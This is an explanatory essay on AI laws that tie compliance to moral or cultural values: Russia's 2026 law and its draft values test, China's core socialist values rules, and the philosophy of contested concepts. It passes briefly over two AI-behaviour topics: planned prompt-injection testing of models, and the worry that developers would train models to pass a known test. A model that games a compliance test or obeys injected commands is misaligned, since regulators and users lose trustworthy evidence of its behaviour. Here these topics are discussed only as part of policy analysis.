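# AI laws that require compliance with moral or cultural values, and the expert bodies that define compliance

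## What a value requirement is and how its definition is delegated

A value requirement is a legal duty for AI systems, set by a law or government contract, that is stated in terms of a moral, cultural or political value rather than a measurable property. Russia's law on large AI models names "traditional spiritual and moral values", Chinese rules name "core socialist values", federal contracts in the United States call for "ideological neutrality", and the European Union's AI Act refers to fundamental rights. New York City makes employers commission bias audits of their hiring software. The legal text seldom describes what a compliant system does. A delegated body decides that instead, so developers have to find out what that body does to know what the law requires. The body may be a ministry, a standards committee, a testing institute, an ethics committee, a purchasing agency or a private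 auditor.

### Encrypting a laptop and respecting a value

By contrast, *201 CMR 17.00*, a data-security rule from the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation, sets an ordinary technical requirement. In force since 2010, it calls for businesses to encrypt all personal information on laptops and other portable devices. It defines encryption as turning data into a form that has no assignable meaning without a confidential process or key. An inspector can check compliance by trying to read a laptop's disk without the key. If two inspectors disagree, one of them has made a mistake that a third can find.

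Other parts of the same rule are less precise. Firewalls must be "reasonably up-to-date", and the security duties apply only where they are technically feasible, a standard that takes reasonableness into account, according to guidance from the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation. Technical and value requirements therefore differ by degree, and much ordinary law falls between the two. But people agree on what a firewall is for, which helps them judge whether one is reasonably up to date, whereas the purpose of a value requirement can itself be disputed.

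Russia's AI law of July 2026 sets both technical conditions and a value requirement for models that seek "sovereign" or "national" status. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, such a model must have at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), process requests in data centres on Russian soil, and have confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and traditional values. Anyone with access to the model can count its parameters, but there is no similar count for compliance with values, and the statute leaves the confirmation procedure to the government.

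The usual reason for writing a law this way is that the conduct is too varied to define with a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of road traffic, where the law combines a speed limit with a rule against careless driving because no single measurement captures all the ways of driving badly. A detailed list of cases risks excluding related situations that the drafters did not think of, as Anesa (2014) points out in *Defining Legal Vagueness*. This risk is greater with a chatbot, since people can ask it anything.

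Legislators also use value terms because the terms were already in circulation. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* traces how ethical principles that engineers, researchers and expert groups drafted from about 2010 onwards passed into the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. Value terms also make a law easier to pass, because legislators who would never agree on a definition of dignity can all vote for a law that requires respect for it. Lawyers disagree about whether these advantages justify giving people less clear notice of what the law requires.

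### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

People call value words "vague" and mean several different things by it, which call for different remedies.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings, each clear enough by itself. Anesa's example is "coke ovens" in a European directive on environmental assessment, which lists them under the mineral industry, so readers know that "coke" means the fuel and not the drink. "Family" can mean a household or a whole network of relatives, but the rest of the sentence usually shows which, so ambiguity is rarely the problem with a value requirement.

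A vague word has one meaning with an unclear boundary. A new tyre is not bald and a tyre worn down to the cords is, but for some tyres in between, a careful speaker cannot say either way, even after measuring the tread exactly. In everyday use, "too vague" can instead mean not specific enough. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that both his children were over 21. The officer called this too vague, since some employees' children qualify for insurance until they turn 26. There was no borderline case, and the officer just needed the children's ages. A law that says only "moral values" is unspecific in the same harmless way, and a list of the values would fix that much.

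A list of values would not settle disagreement about what each value is. The philosopher W. B. Gallie named this problem in a lecture to the Aristotelian Society. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) compared two disputes about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean but disagree about which paint was used. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about the picture but differ over the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought that some disputes of the second kind never end, and that the people in them are not confused.

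Gallie set conditions for such a concept. People must use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts but be valued as a whole, and people must be able to rank the parts differently without absurdity. The achievement must also be open to unpredictable change as circumstances change. Each party must know that others use the word differently, have some grasp of their criteria, and defend its own use against theirs.

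To illustrate this, Gallie invented a sport, something like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team concentrates on speed, and others on direction, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. Gallie argues that the teams are playing the same game so long as each style descends from a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play, but whose features they weigh differently. This is his answer to the objection that the teams are simply doing different things, and that the quarrel would disappear if one were called the best fast bowlers and another the best straight bowlers.

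That reply gives a drafter something to check. If two officials use one phrase and have no common model behind it, they may really have two concepts, and a second phrase would end the argument. Most of the values in AI laws probably do not come apart so easily. (Nor is the problem peculiar to old moral words: *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds several of Gallie's conditions in "general intelligence", which AI companies define in rival ways with money riding on the result.)

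Philosophers disagree about how these defects relate. Gallie noted that a contested concept is also liable to be ambiguous at first and persistently vague. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, holds that the indeterminacy of words such as "reasonable" is not true vagueness. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and denied that abstract standards are vague at all. He argued that they require the reader to work out a theory of, say, due care, and that this theory settles which conduct meets the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the good point in reply that no decent theory of driving will identify the molecule of tyre rubber that makes the difference between careful and careless. A value word can have unclear borderline cases as well as a disputed core meaning.

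Numerical limits settle only borderline cases. A minimum tread depth determines which tyres are too worn, and it hardly matters that the exact figure is a little arbitrary. Some limits still leave small gaps, which a further rule can fill. An Ontario regulation once forbade taking a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long, and the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whom Anesa quotes, wondered about a frog with only one tibia that long.

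Suppose the championship in Gallie's skittles example went to the fastest team, as measured by a speed gun. Everyone would accept the readings, but supporters of the spin team would still believe their team plays best, and they would resent having the title decided on speed. A legislature could make the readings legally final, and courts would apply them, but this would settle the legal question by taking a side. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue more generally that when basic values are incommensurable, a regulation can escape the conflict only by presupposing a ranking that some people reject.

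### Five decisions between a value and a verdict

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI evaluators borrow the method social scientists have long used to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias. Evaluators first narrow the many meanings of a concept to an explicit definition that ties it to something observable, then build a measuring instrument and apply it. To measure text that demeans social groups, the paper's running example, an evaluator picks the groups, then a definition, then some patterns to look for (likening a group to an animal or a disease), and then counts those patterns in a system's output. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people who know nothing about classifiers join the argument about meaning. It also separates the complaint that the definition is wrong from the complaint that the test does not match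 the definition, which are often confused.

A count of patterns is still not a verdict, and the law needs a verdict. Getting there from a value takes five decisions:

1. What does the value mean?
2. What counts as evidence that a system respects it?
3. Who does the testing?
4. What score passes?
5. Who makes the final decision?

A statute could settle all of these, but more often it settles one or two, and each of the others can go to a different body. A ministry might publish the definition, a standards committee might write the question bank (the collection of prompts that testers put to the model), the developer might run the test, and an agency might set the pass mark and make the final decision. Each body fills the gaps left by earlier ones, so a tester who receives a definition with too little detail will add the missing detail, perhaps without noticing.

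A delegated body also cannot count on finding a ready-made definition in the research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of papers on aligning AI with social values, finds that these papers often don't make clear which concept they mean, how they turn it into a test, or whose values count and why. An agency that adopts an academic "values" benchmark may therefore be adopting an unstated definition.

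### An unhappy marriage

Suppose a law requires chatbots to respect "a strong family". The phrase comes from the President of Russia's *Указ Президента РФ от 9 ноября 2022 г. № 809* (2022), a decree on traditional values that lists it with dignity, mercy and others without ranking them. The rest of this example is invented. A user writes that she has been married for eleven years and has two children. She and her husband barely speak. There is no violence, but the marriage has long been unhappy, and she asks whether she should leave.

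One chatbot encourages her to try to repair the marriage (the "repair answer"). It suggests counselling and ways to start a difficult conversation, mentions what a stable home can mean to the children, and advises her not to decide anything for six months.

Another chatbot gives what we will call the open answer. It asks what has made her unhappy and whether her husband knows. It explains what staying or leaving might involve for her and the children, tells her where to find a counsellor and a family lawyer, and says that either choice can be responsible.

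Two reviewers, Marta and Tomas, grade the replies. Marta thinks a strong family is one that stays together under strain. She passes the repair answer but fails the open one for treating the end of a family as one option among others. Tomas thinks a family is strong when its members treat each other with care and honesty. He passes the open answer but fails the repair one for urging a woman to stay before asking her what was wrong. Both have read the law and the same two texts correctly. Their disagreement fits Endicott's definition of contestability, in which people who know all the facts can still reasonably disagree about whether a word applies. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem with the short principles that developers write for their models, such as "be helpful". In response to a student's request, a model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns,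 or only explain the concepts, and each choice could be defended as the helpful one.

The first decision, on meaning, would resolve the disagreement between Marta and Tomas if someone made it openly. A ministry could define a strong family as one that lasts. Tomas would think the definition wrong, but he could apply it. If the ministry instead defined a strong family as "stable and loving", it would include both qualities without establishing which matters more, and the two reviewers would keep disagreeing.

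Someone then has to choose the evidence. A tester might read whole answers or use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value, such as how often the chatbot mentions counselling before divorce. Both answers might score well on that measure. If the criterion only forbids bad advice, a chatbot that refuses to discuss marriage gets a perfect score without helping anyone. The choice of questions matters at least as much. If the user added that her husband beats her, Marta and Tomas would probably both want the chatbot to help her get to safety. If most of the questions were like this, reviewers would appear to agree on what a strong family is, but only because the questions rarely tested it.

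Someone must next choose the testers, and when the definition gives little detail, that choice alone can decide the result. Wallach and colleagues discuss this choice for demeaning text, where the annotators could be sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or cheap crowdworkers, each bringing something different. For the marriage question, the testers might be clergy, family therapists, the developer's own staff, or a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another model's answers. Replacing clergy with therapists might replace testers who judge as Marta does with testers who judge as Tomas does, even if the law and the chatbot stay the same.

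The pass mark, which looks like the most technical of the five decisions, affects how often the reviewers' disagreement changes the verdict, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about families. Say the bank has 100 questions about family life. On 80 of them, both reviewers accept everything the chatbot says. The other 20 resemble the marriage question, and the chatbot always gives the open answer to those, so Marta scores it 80 and Tomas scores it 100. With a pass mark of 75, it passes whoever grades it, and the record doesn't show their disagreement. With any pass mark above 80, such as 90, it fails with Marta and passes with Tomas. If the chatbot always gave the repair answer instead, the two scores would be swapped.

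Someone then has to turn the score into a legal result. An agency might treat the testing institute's figure as binding or as advice it can override, and a court might review the agency's decision. Courts often deal with competent readers who apply the same text in opposite ways. In *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man had towed a chicken coop with iron wheels along the road behind his tractor. The law forbade using a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act, because iron wheels damage roads.

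The appeal court gave its reasons, and they bound later cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers who train models on written principles have neglected mechanisms like this, and that arbitrary outcomes are the likely result. In one exercise by the AI company Anthropic, members of the public proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A delegated body that gives only a pass or fail, without reasons, creates much the same problem. The next developer whose chatbot gives the open answer does not know why the last one failed, or even whether Marta graded it.

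## Russia: testing AI models for traditional values

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's AI law in late July 2026. The law requires a values check for "sovereign" and "national" models, and in November the Digital Development Ministry published draft rules for the check. Under the drafts, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, a computer-science institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would grade the models' answers. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027, and there is no public record of any model taking the test yet.

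### Which models the law covers

Federal Law 243-FZ has 13 articles and covers only "large foundation models". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists six conditions that a program must meet to count as one. It must match or exceed people at intellectual tasks, learn from datasets, produce information, decisions or predictions for goals that people set, serve as a base for other software, handle a wide range of tasks, and have at least 1 billion parameters. The paper's examples include YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The law excludes website recommendation systems and other narrow tools, according to the law firm Denuo's briefing *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo adds that the foundation models businesses use today start at about 3 billion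 parameters, so every general chatbot on the market probably meets the threshold.

The values test is a condition for two optional statuses, "sovereign" and "national", and developers can offer such a model without passing it. For either status, the developer must be a Russian legal entity, meaning one in which Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens with no second nationality, control more than half of the votes. The Russian data centres that handle users' requests must also store the data and belong to Russian companies.

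A sovereign model must be made entirely by its Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce the whole development cycle, including the values of the model's parameters before training. A national model may contain foreign parts, even a complete foreign model, if those parts have an open-source licence. Denuo gives the Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of what companies build on.

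In return, developers get state support in the form of funding, property, guarantees or information. They may also train on publicly available copyrighted works without the rights holders' consent and, Denuo assumes, without paying them. The November drafts would also give them access to state data, except personal information and legally protected secrets. Developers could request data that is not yet in the state's catalogues, according to the Prime news agency's report *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

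### How a voluntary test can bind

The test is voluntary, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), but passing it makes a model eligible for state support and government contracts. The law does not ban the use of other models, including foreign ones. However, it lets the government specify cases in which people may use only sovereign or national models, which could make the test hard to avoid.

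The bill's explanatory note mainly mentioned state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be longer. In June, officials planned to introduce the models first at important critical-infrastructure sites, according to *Григоренко* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. By late November, the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, was also speaking of priority use in education, health care and public administration, Tserkovny reports in *Шадаев* (2026). Priority use is weaker than exclusive use, and the government has not yet reserved any uses for these models.

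Suppose a company sells a homework helper to state schools, and the helper runs on a model whose developer never applied for status. The company can keep selling it as long as schools are free to choose. If the government restricts schools to models with status, the company has to switch to one or lose its customers, even though neither it nor the developer has broken any rule. The legal difference between a ban and a condition for state support, which a later section covers, matters little to this company because schools are its whole market. The test might remain optional in practice for a developer that sells mostly to private firms.

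At first, a reservation would mainly affect new systems. Until 1 September 2032, it would not apply to systems that use a model created or already in operation by 1 March 2027, as long as those systems process and store their data in Russia.

On 26 November, the day before his ministry announced the draft procedure, Shadaev also predicted that Russia would register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027. He may simply have known which developers were ready to apply, but his prediction gives him some reason to hope that the values test will not stop the sovereign models.

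### Seventeen values without a ranking

The law does not define traditional values, and the government does not plan a separate list for AI. As Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, explained in August, the basic concepts already stand in Decree 809, the 2022 decree of the President of Russia from which the "strong family" example came. The decree lists seventeen values:

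- life
- dignity
- human rights and freedoms
- patriotism
- civic-mindedness
- service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate
- high moral ideals
- a strong family
- creative labour
- the priority of the spiritual over the material
- humanism
- mercy
- justice
- collectivism
- mutual aid and mutual respect
- historical memory and the continuity of generations
- the unity of the peoples of Russia

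Readers from almost any country would accept most of the values on the list, but the list does not help much when two of them conflict. For example, a user of conscription age might ask a chatbot how to apply for alternative civilian service, which the Russian constitution allows. One answer might only explain the procedure, while another might first encourage him to consider serving in the army. A reviewer who starts from "human rights and freedoms" would probably prefer the first answer, but one who starts from "service to the Fatherland", which is also on the list, might fail that answer.

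The decree is more specific about what it opposes than about what it supports. It describes a "destructive ideology" that includes cultivating selfishness and permissiveness, and denying patriotism, marriage and Russia's positive contribution to world history. It is easier for a tester to check a model's answers for such denial than for respect. But both replies to the conscript and both replies to the unhappy wife would pass a test based only on what the decree opposes.

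Russian commentators immediately saw that these values would be hard to measure. *Нейросеть, вы духовная? А историческую память уважаете?* (2026), published in August by the regional news site Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei, mocked the idea with some fairly good questions, such as what a wrong answer to "What is historical memory?" looks like and how many points a neural network gets for patriotism. Antipov, writing more seriously, called turning civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria the scheme's main unsolved problem.

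### How the bill changed

The first draft of the law already referred to traditional values. The ministry held a consultation on it from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). The draft covered AI in general and assigned responsibilities to developers, operators, service owners and users. The law firm KKMP counted seven principles in it: "consideration and respect" for traditional values, the primacy of human rights, respect for autonomy and free will, a risk-based approach, good conditions for developing the technology, technological independence, and security.

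Businesses objected to much of the bill, arguing that it would raise the cost of adopting AI, delay products, push development abroad and cut Russians off from advanced technology, according to *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, an article by the independent Russian outlet Meduza. The strongest objections were to the rules on sovereign and national status. The first version required sovereign and national models to be developed in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using Russian datasets. Companies said that no model in the country met every condition for sovereignty, because all Russian developers used foreign components and open datasets. Denuo reports that a presidential council on civil legislation found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright.

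The government made concessions in stages. By late May it had lifted the limits on training data but kept a third category of "trusted" models, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The June version cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and confined it to large foundation models. It also dropped the trusted category, a ban on cross-border AI and the provisions on liability. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in its first reading on 7 July and in its second and third on 8 July.

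The values principle had also drawn questions, but it stayed in the final text, as Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) notes. Perhaps it stayed because businesses could not say what it would cost them. Unlike the price of retraining a model on Russian data, companies cannot estimate the price of complying with "mercy" until someone writes the test, and as of July nobody had. By leaving the definition for later, the legislature also deferred the argument about it to working groups and subordinate rules, which fewer people follow.

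The surviving text mentions values twice. The principle of "consideration and respect" is only a general guide for AI regulation, but the condition for sovereign or national status has consequences, because a developer who fails to meet it gets neither the support nor the reserved markets.

### From several laboratories to one

In late July and early August, officials and companies met at Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation, to discuss a testing procedure. In the version Antipov describes, the developer would first check its own model by a common method and submit the results, with a description of the model's architecture and content filters. An accredited laboratory would then review the results and could run spot checks. Its experts would use prompt injection, hiding malicious commands in the model's input to get it to break its own rules. The Digital Development Ministry would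 help draw up the criteria with the FSB, Russia's security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control.

Participants had agreed on independent laboratories "and not one designated organisation", according to CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026). But the draft regulation that governs the test makes the Ivannikov Institute the only tester. The ministry announced this draft, project 173286 on the government's portal for draft regulations, as part of a package on 27 November, and the independent channel TV Rain reported on it three days later.

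Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) sets out the order of events. The developer gets an expert opinion from the institute and then applies to the ministry. The ministry checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development takes the final decision, on a proposal from its subcommission on AI, and a model that succeeds goes into a public register. So the decision has moved too, since in August the ministry was to have the last word. Set against the five decisions between a value and a verdict, the two versions compare like this:

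| Decision | Plan reported in August | Drafts of November |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the values | Decree 809, with no separate list for AI | No new definition reported |
| Evidence | Self-assessment, benchmarks, attempts to break the model's restrictions | Test tasks, reference data, judge models |
| Tester | Several accredited laboratories | The Ivannikov Institute |
| Pass mark | None reported | None reported |
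| Final decision | Digital Development Ministry | Government commission, after the ministry and the security agencies |

One argument for using a single institute is that every developer at least faces the same test. If several laboratories competed for clients, developers could choose the most lenient one. Laboratories might also interpret "a strong family" differently, so a model's status would depend on where its developer applied. Because the federal budget would pay for the work, the institute would also have no paying customers to please.

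If two competent laboratories test the same model and reach opposite results, their disagreement is useful because it shows everyone that something is wrong with the test. A single institute can make the same mistake on every model, with no second result to reveal it. Sostav describes the institute as an "independent" laboratory, which may be true in the sense that no developer owns it. But it is a state institute, the state pays for this work, and its opinion goes to a ministry that hopes to register models by spring.

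### What the draft leaves open

TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test. A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that the servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API, the interface through which other programs send it questions. The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, presumably answers approved in advance. It could use judge models to grade the answers.

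Unlimited access is the strongest part of this design because it lets the institute ask thousands of questions, then repeat and reword them to check whether the model answers well consistently. Under the August plan, the institute would have relied much more on developers' self-assessments. None of the November accounts mentions the self-assessment or the prompt injections, so it is unclear whether the test would still cover users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

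The accounts of the draft give much less detail on how answers become a result. TV Rain, Sostav and Kommersant's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) report no pass mark, and none of them describes a way to appeal. The final regulation could still add both. Without a pass mark, a developer cannot tell how many bad answers would fail a model. The result also depends on how the institute combines the scores. For example, if a test has 170 questions, ten for each value in the decree, a model that fails all ten on the family but answers everything else acceptably scores 94 per cent. It passes if the overall pass mark is 90 per cent, but fails if each value has its own pass mark. Either rule is defensible, but only the first lets a developer make up for a weak result on one value with a strong result on another.

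The institute would check models against Russian legislation, which gives testers a good deal of text to work from, and against traditional values. It is also unclear from the reports whether it would score the two separately. If it reports one combined result, a developer may not learn whether its model failed because an answer was illegal or because a grader found it disrespectful.

The reports do not identify the judge models either. A judge model's standard for a good answer comes from its own training as well as from the reference data. If the institute built its judge on a foreign open model, as many Russian companies do with their products, the judge could contain some of the foreign assumptions that the test is meant to catch. The institute could check for this by having people regrade a sample of the answers, but TV Rain mentions no such check.

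Experts whom Vedomosti consulted in August wanted a fixed set of test prompts, requirements for reproducible results and rules for retesting a model after its developer changes it. The November reports contain nothing on retesting. The package also requires that the developer of a national model be free to retrain it, even when this changes what the model does. Without a retesting rule, a developer could pass in March and release a noticeably different model in June under the same entry in the register.

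It is unclear from the reports whether the commission could reject a model that the institute had approved, or register one that had failed. The security agencies must also approve each application, and it is unclear on what grounds they could refuse. If they can object on grounds of values, they could refuse a model that the institute had approved without ever having published their criteria.

### Yandex's benchmark and the argument over secrecy

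In August Yandex, which makes one of Russia's main chatbots, presented the government with a concept for a national dataset to check AI systems against spiritual and moral values and the needs of the Russian market, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026). A working group on AI regulation discussed the concept on 13 August. The dataset would contain tasks and reference data for a benchmark that shows whether a model fits "the spirit of the times and the country's values", a source told the newspaper Kommersant.

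One source mentioned "the spirit of the times" alongside traditional values. Traditions are supposed to outlast current attitudes, so a benchmark that follows both would need a rule for cases where they differ. This was only one source's description, but it suggests that the people in the room were using the terms loosely.

Yandex has an obvious interest in the result. An industry source told the news outlet RBC in June that Yandex's model would qualify as national and Sberbank's as sovereign. A company that helps write the reference answers will also know better than its rivals which answers score well. On the other hand, Yandex has years of practice in filtering its products' output for Russian users, and the ministry wanted to build on the industry's experience. Developers proposed that a commission of government, business and expert organisations decide what goes into the dataset, which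 would at least reduce any one company's influence. The proposal was still undecided in August, and its outcome is unclear from the November reports.

The sharpest dispute was over whether to keep the test dataset secret. According to Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI's 'spiritual and moral values'*, the FSB wanted it confidential so that developers could not train their models to pass. Business representatives answered that a secret benchmark would be too complex and would slow development. Both sides had a point, and a later section covers how publishing or hiding questions affects test results. Secrecy also makes a value requirement harder to follow, because if the law does not define the values and nobody may see the questions, developers have no text from which to learn what the state expects.

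The November draft somewhat favours the companies. It requires the test tasks to be updated and published openly, but no more than once a year. It sets no minimum, so on its face, publication every third year would comply. As TV Rain reports it, the rule also covers only the tasks and does not mention the reference data. If the institute published the question about the unhappy marriage but not the approved reply, developers would know that the test covers the family but would still have to guess whether the grader would agree with Marta or Tomas.

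### The questions the institute already has

Three of the institute's staff had already discussed AI regulation in May 2026, six months before the ministry's drafts, in a talk about a draft national standard for secure AI software. In their slides, *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) argue that AI regulation should be based on what technology can actually do. They observe that people already ignore legislative initiatives that have no clear criteria and no tools for checking compliance, and conclude that requirements need to be backed by available tools.

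The slides predate the institute's values-testing task and do not discuss it, so they should not be read as a protest against it. Their general standard is still sensible, and it applies rather well to the later drafts. The institute would now have to supply the missing criteria and tools itself.

The same slides present SLAVA, a benchmark of about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography in Russia and other post-Soviet countries. SLAVA grades its questions by three levels of "provocativeness", meaning how sensitive people are about the topic. Some tasks come from official sources that the slides describe as close to the position of the Russian state, including the national school-leaving examination and open examination questions from leading universities. Specialists at the institute and at RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains civil servants, wrote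 others, and experts from several disciplines reviewed the set.

The two organisations also built GRACE-LLM, a system that runs such tests automatically and supports over 50 models. It generates questions and rewords them in more than ten ways without changing their meaning. This is a strength, because a model that has memorised one wording may fail on another. Some of the system's more than 30 measures compare answers with a reference, and others rely on the judgement of another language model. This approach is close to the method in the November draft, which probably helps explain why the ministry chose this institute.

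No source reports that the institute will use SLAVA for the values test, and it would be only a partial fit. Examination questions normally have official answers, so a benchmark made from them can show whether a model gives the state's position on a historical event when asked. This is clearly relevant to "historical memory" and perhaps to "patriotism", but much less so to mercy, or to what to tell a woman who has been unhappy for years. If the institute starts from the material it already has, most of the questions may be about history and politics, because those subjects have answer keys.

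### The state's reasons

Russian officials present the test as protection against foreign influence. In November 2026, according to TV Rain, Putin argued that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people. He concluded that Russia should control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models to keep alien values from influencing society. Alexander Zhuravsky, a senior official in the presidential administration, told a forum for the creative industries that Russia needs a sovereign, nationally oriented AI in line with traditional values and that the law should require it, according to Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The law had by then required this for three months, at least for models with status. In its own, drier announcement, the ministry promises safer services for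 citizens and businesses and better conditions for Russian technology.

Even a government that is not authoritarian could reasonably worry that a few foreign companies are shaping how its citizens think about family or history. A model's answers reflect attitudes in its training text and its developers' decisions about what a good answer is, and users cannot easily inspect either.

The test is poorly suited to keeping out "alien values", however, because it does not cover the foreign models most likely to carry them. Their owners cannot apply for status and do not need to. On 2 December Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants that the state urgently needs AI that carries its ideology. He estimated that most of the country's AI users depend on foreign systems, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). The test applies to Russian developers,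 who already had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the state. It is more relevant to national models built on Qwen or DeepSeek, whose makers trained them under China's own value requirement. It would also be more effective if the government reserved many uses for models with status, since the test would then help replace foreign models.

Critics think the real purpose is control. *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow now wants to export the same arrangement. Meduza contrasts Russia's talk of AI ethics abroad with its pressure on foreign models at home. The critics' reading is hard to dismiss because Rapoport spoke of the state's ideology, while the law refers to the people's traditions. The test could serve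 both its stated purpose and state control. Its questions will be better evidence of the balance than speeches, especially whether they cover mercy and dignity or mostly the state and its history.

### The same list in film and the arts

The institute has not yet tested a model, so the best guide to how officials might use the list is how they use it elsewhere. Under Federal Law 324-FZ, in force since 1 March 2026, the Culture Ministry can refuse a film the certificate it needs for distribution if it contains material that discredits traditional values or promotes their denial. The film does not have to support the values, so a comedy about a fishing trip can be certified even if it never mentions patriotism or the family.

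This wording makes the reviewer's task easier in one respect, because refusing a certificate requires finding specific material in the film that discredits traditional values. The distributor can then argue about that scene or cut it. But the reviewer still has to interpret the scene. If a villain sneers at marriage and comes to a bad end, the film could be read as discrediting the family or defending it. The same difficulty arises when a novelist asks a chatbot to write the villain's speech. Chatbots are also harder to review because the institute can only sample what a chatbot might tell its users, whereas a reviewer can watch a whole film.

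State-funded culture must meet a more demanding standard. Under the Russian Ministry of Culture's *Методические рекомендации по оценке проектов и мероприятий, претендующих на получение государственной поддержки* (2025), assessors are to judge whether a project seeking state money matches the goals and tasks of state policy on preserving and strengthening traditional values. They therefore compare the project with a policy as well as with the list of seventeen values. A play that conflicts with none of the values could presumably still be refused a grant because it does nothing to strengthen them.

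"Compliance" in the AI law could mean either standard. The chatbot that told the unhappy wife that staying and leaving can both be responsible choices should pass under the film standard, since it said nothing against families, but would probably fail under the arts funding standard because it did nothing to keep her family together. An institute looking for a precedent might follow the stricter arts funding standard because the AI statuses also attach the values to state support. Developers do not know which standard the institute will choose, so many may train their models to give the safe answer, which is to encourage repairing the marriage, before the institute has graded any replies.

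## China: core socialist values as a list of risks and a pass mark

China has legally required chatbots to comply with core socialist values since August 2023, and companies have put more than a thousand services through the required checks. Each company tests its own model with its own questions, whereas Russia's drafts assign the testing to one institute. The Chinese tests follow a national standard that lists 31 risks and sets a pass mark of 90 per cent.

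### Twelve values in one clause

The duty comes from Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued jointly with six other agencies. Anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Measures do not list these values, but they are on posters and in schoolbooks all over China. The Communist Party has promoted the same twelve since 2012, in three groups:

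- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the citizen: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

Like Russia's seventeen values, the twelve have no ranking for cases where, say, freedom and harmony conflict.

Article 4 requires services to uphold the values and then immediately lists prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The wording doesn't make clear whether a service upholds the values just by avoiding that content or has to do something more. Article 5 mentions "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, but only as something for the state to encourage.

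The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. A Chinese company can't opt out by giving up a status, as a Russian developer can. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

An earlier draft, from April 2023, was stricter. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the draft required companies to meet the goals in every case and threatened a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version requires them to take effective measures towards the goals, and it drops the fine. The later pass mark of 90 per cent would make little sense under a law that forbade every bad answer. Providers that pass are still responsible as producers of the content, and when they discover an illegal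 answer they must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter.

### From the regulator to the company's own questions

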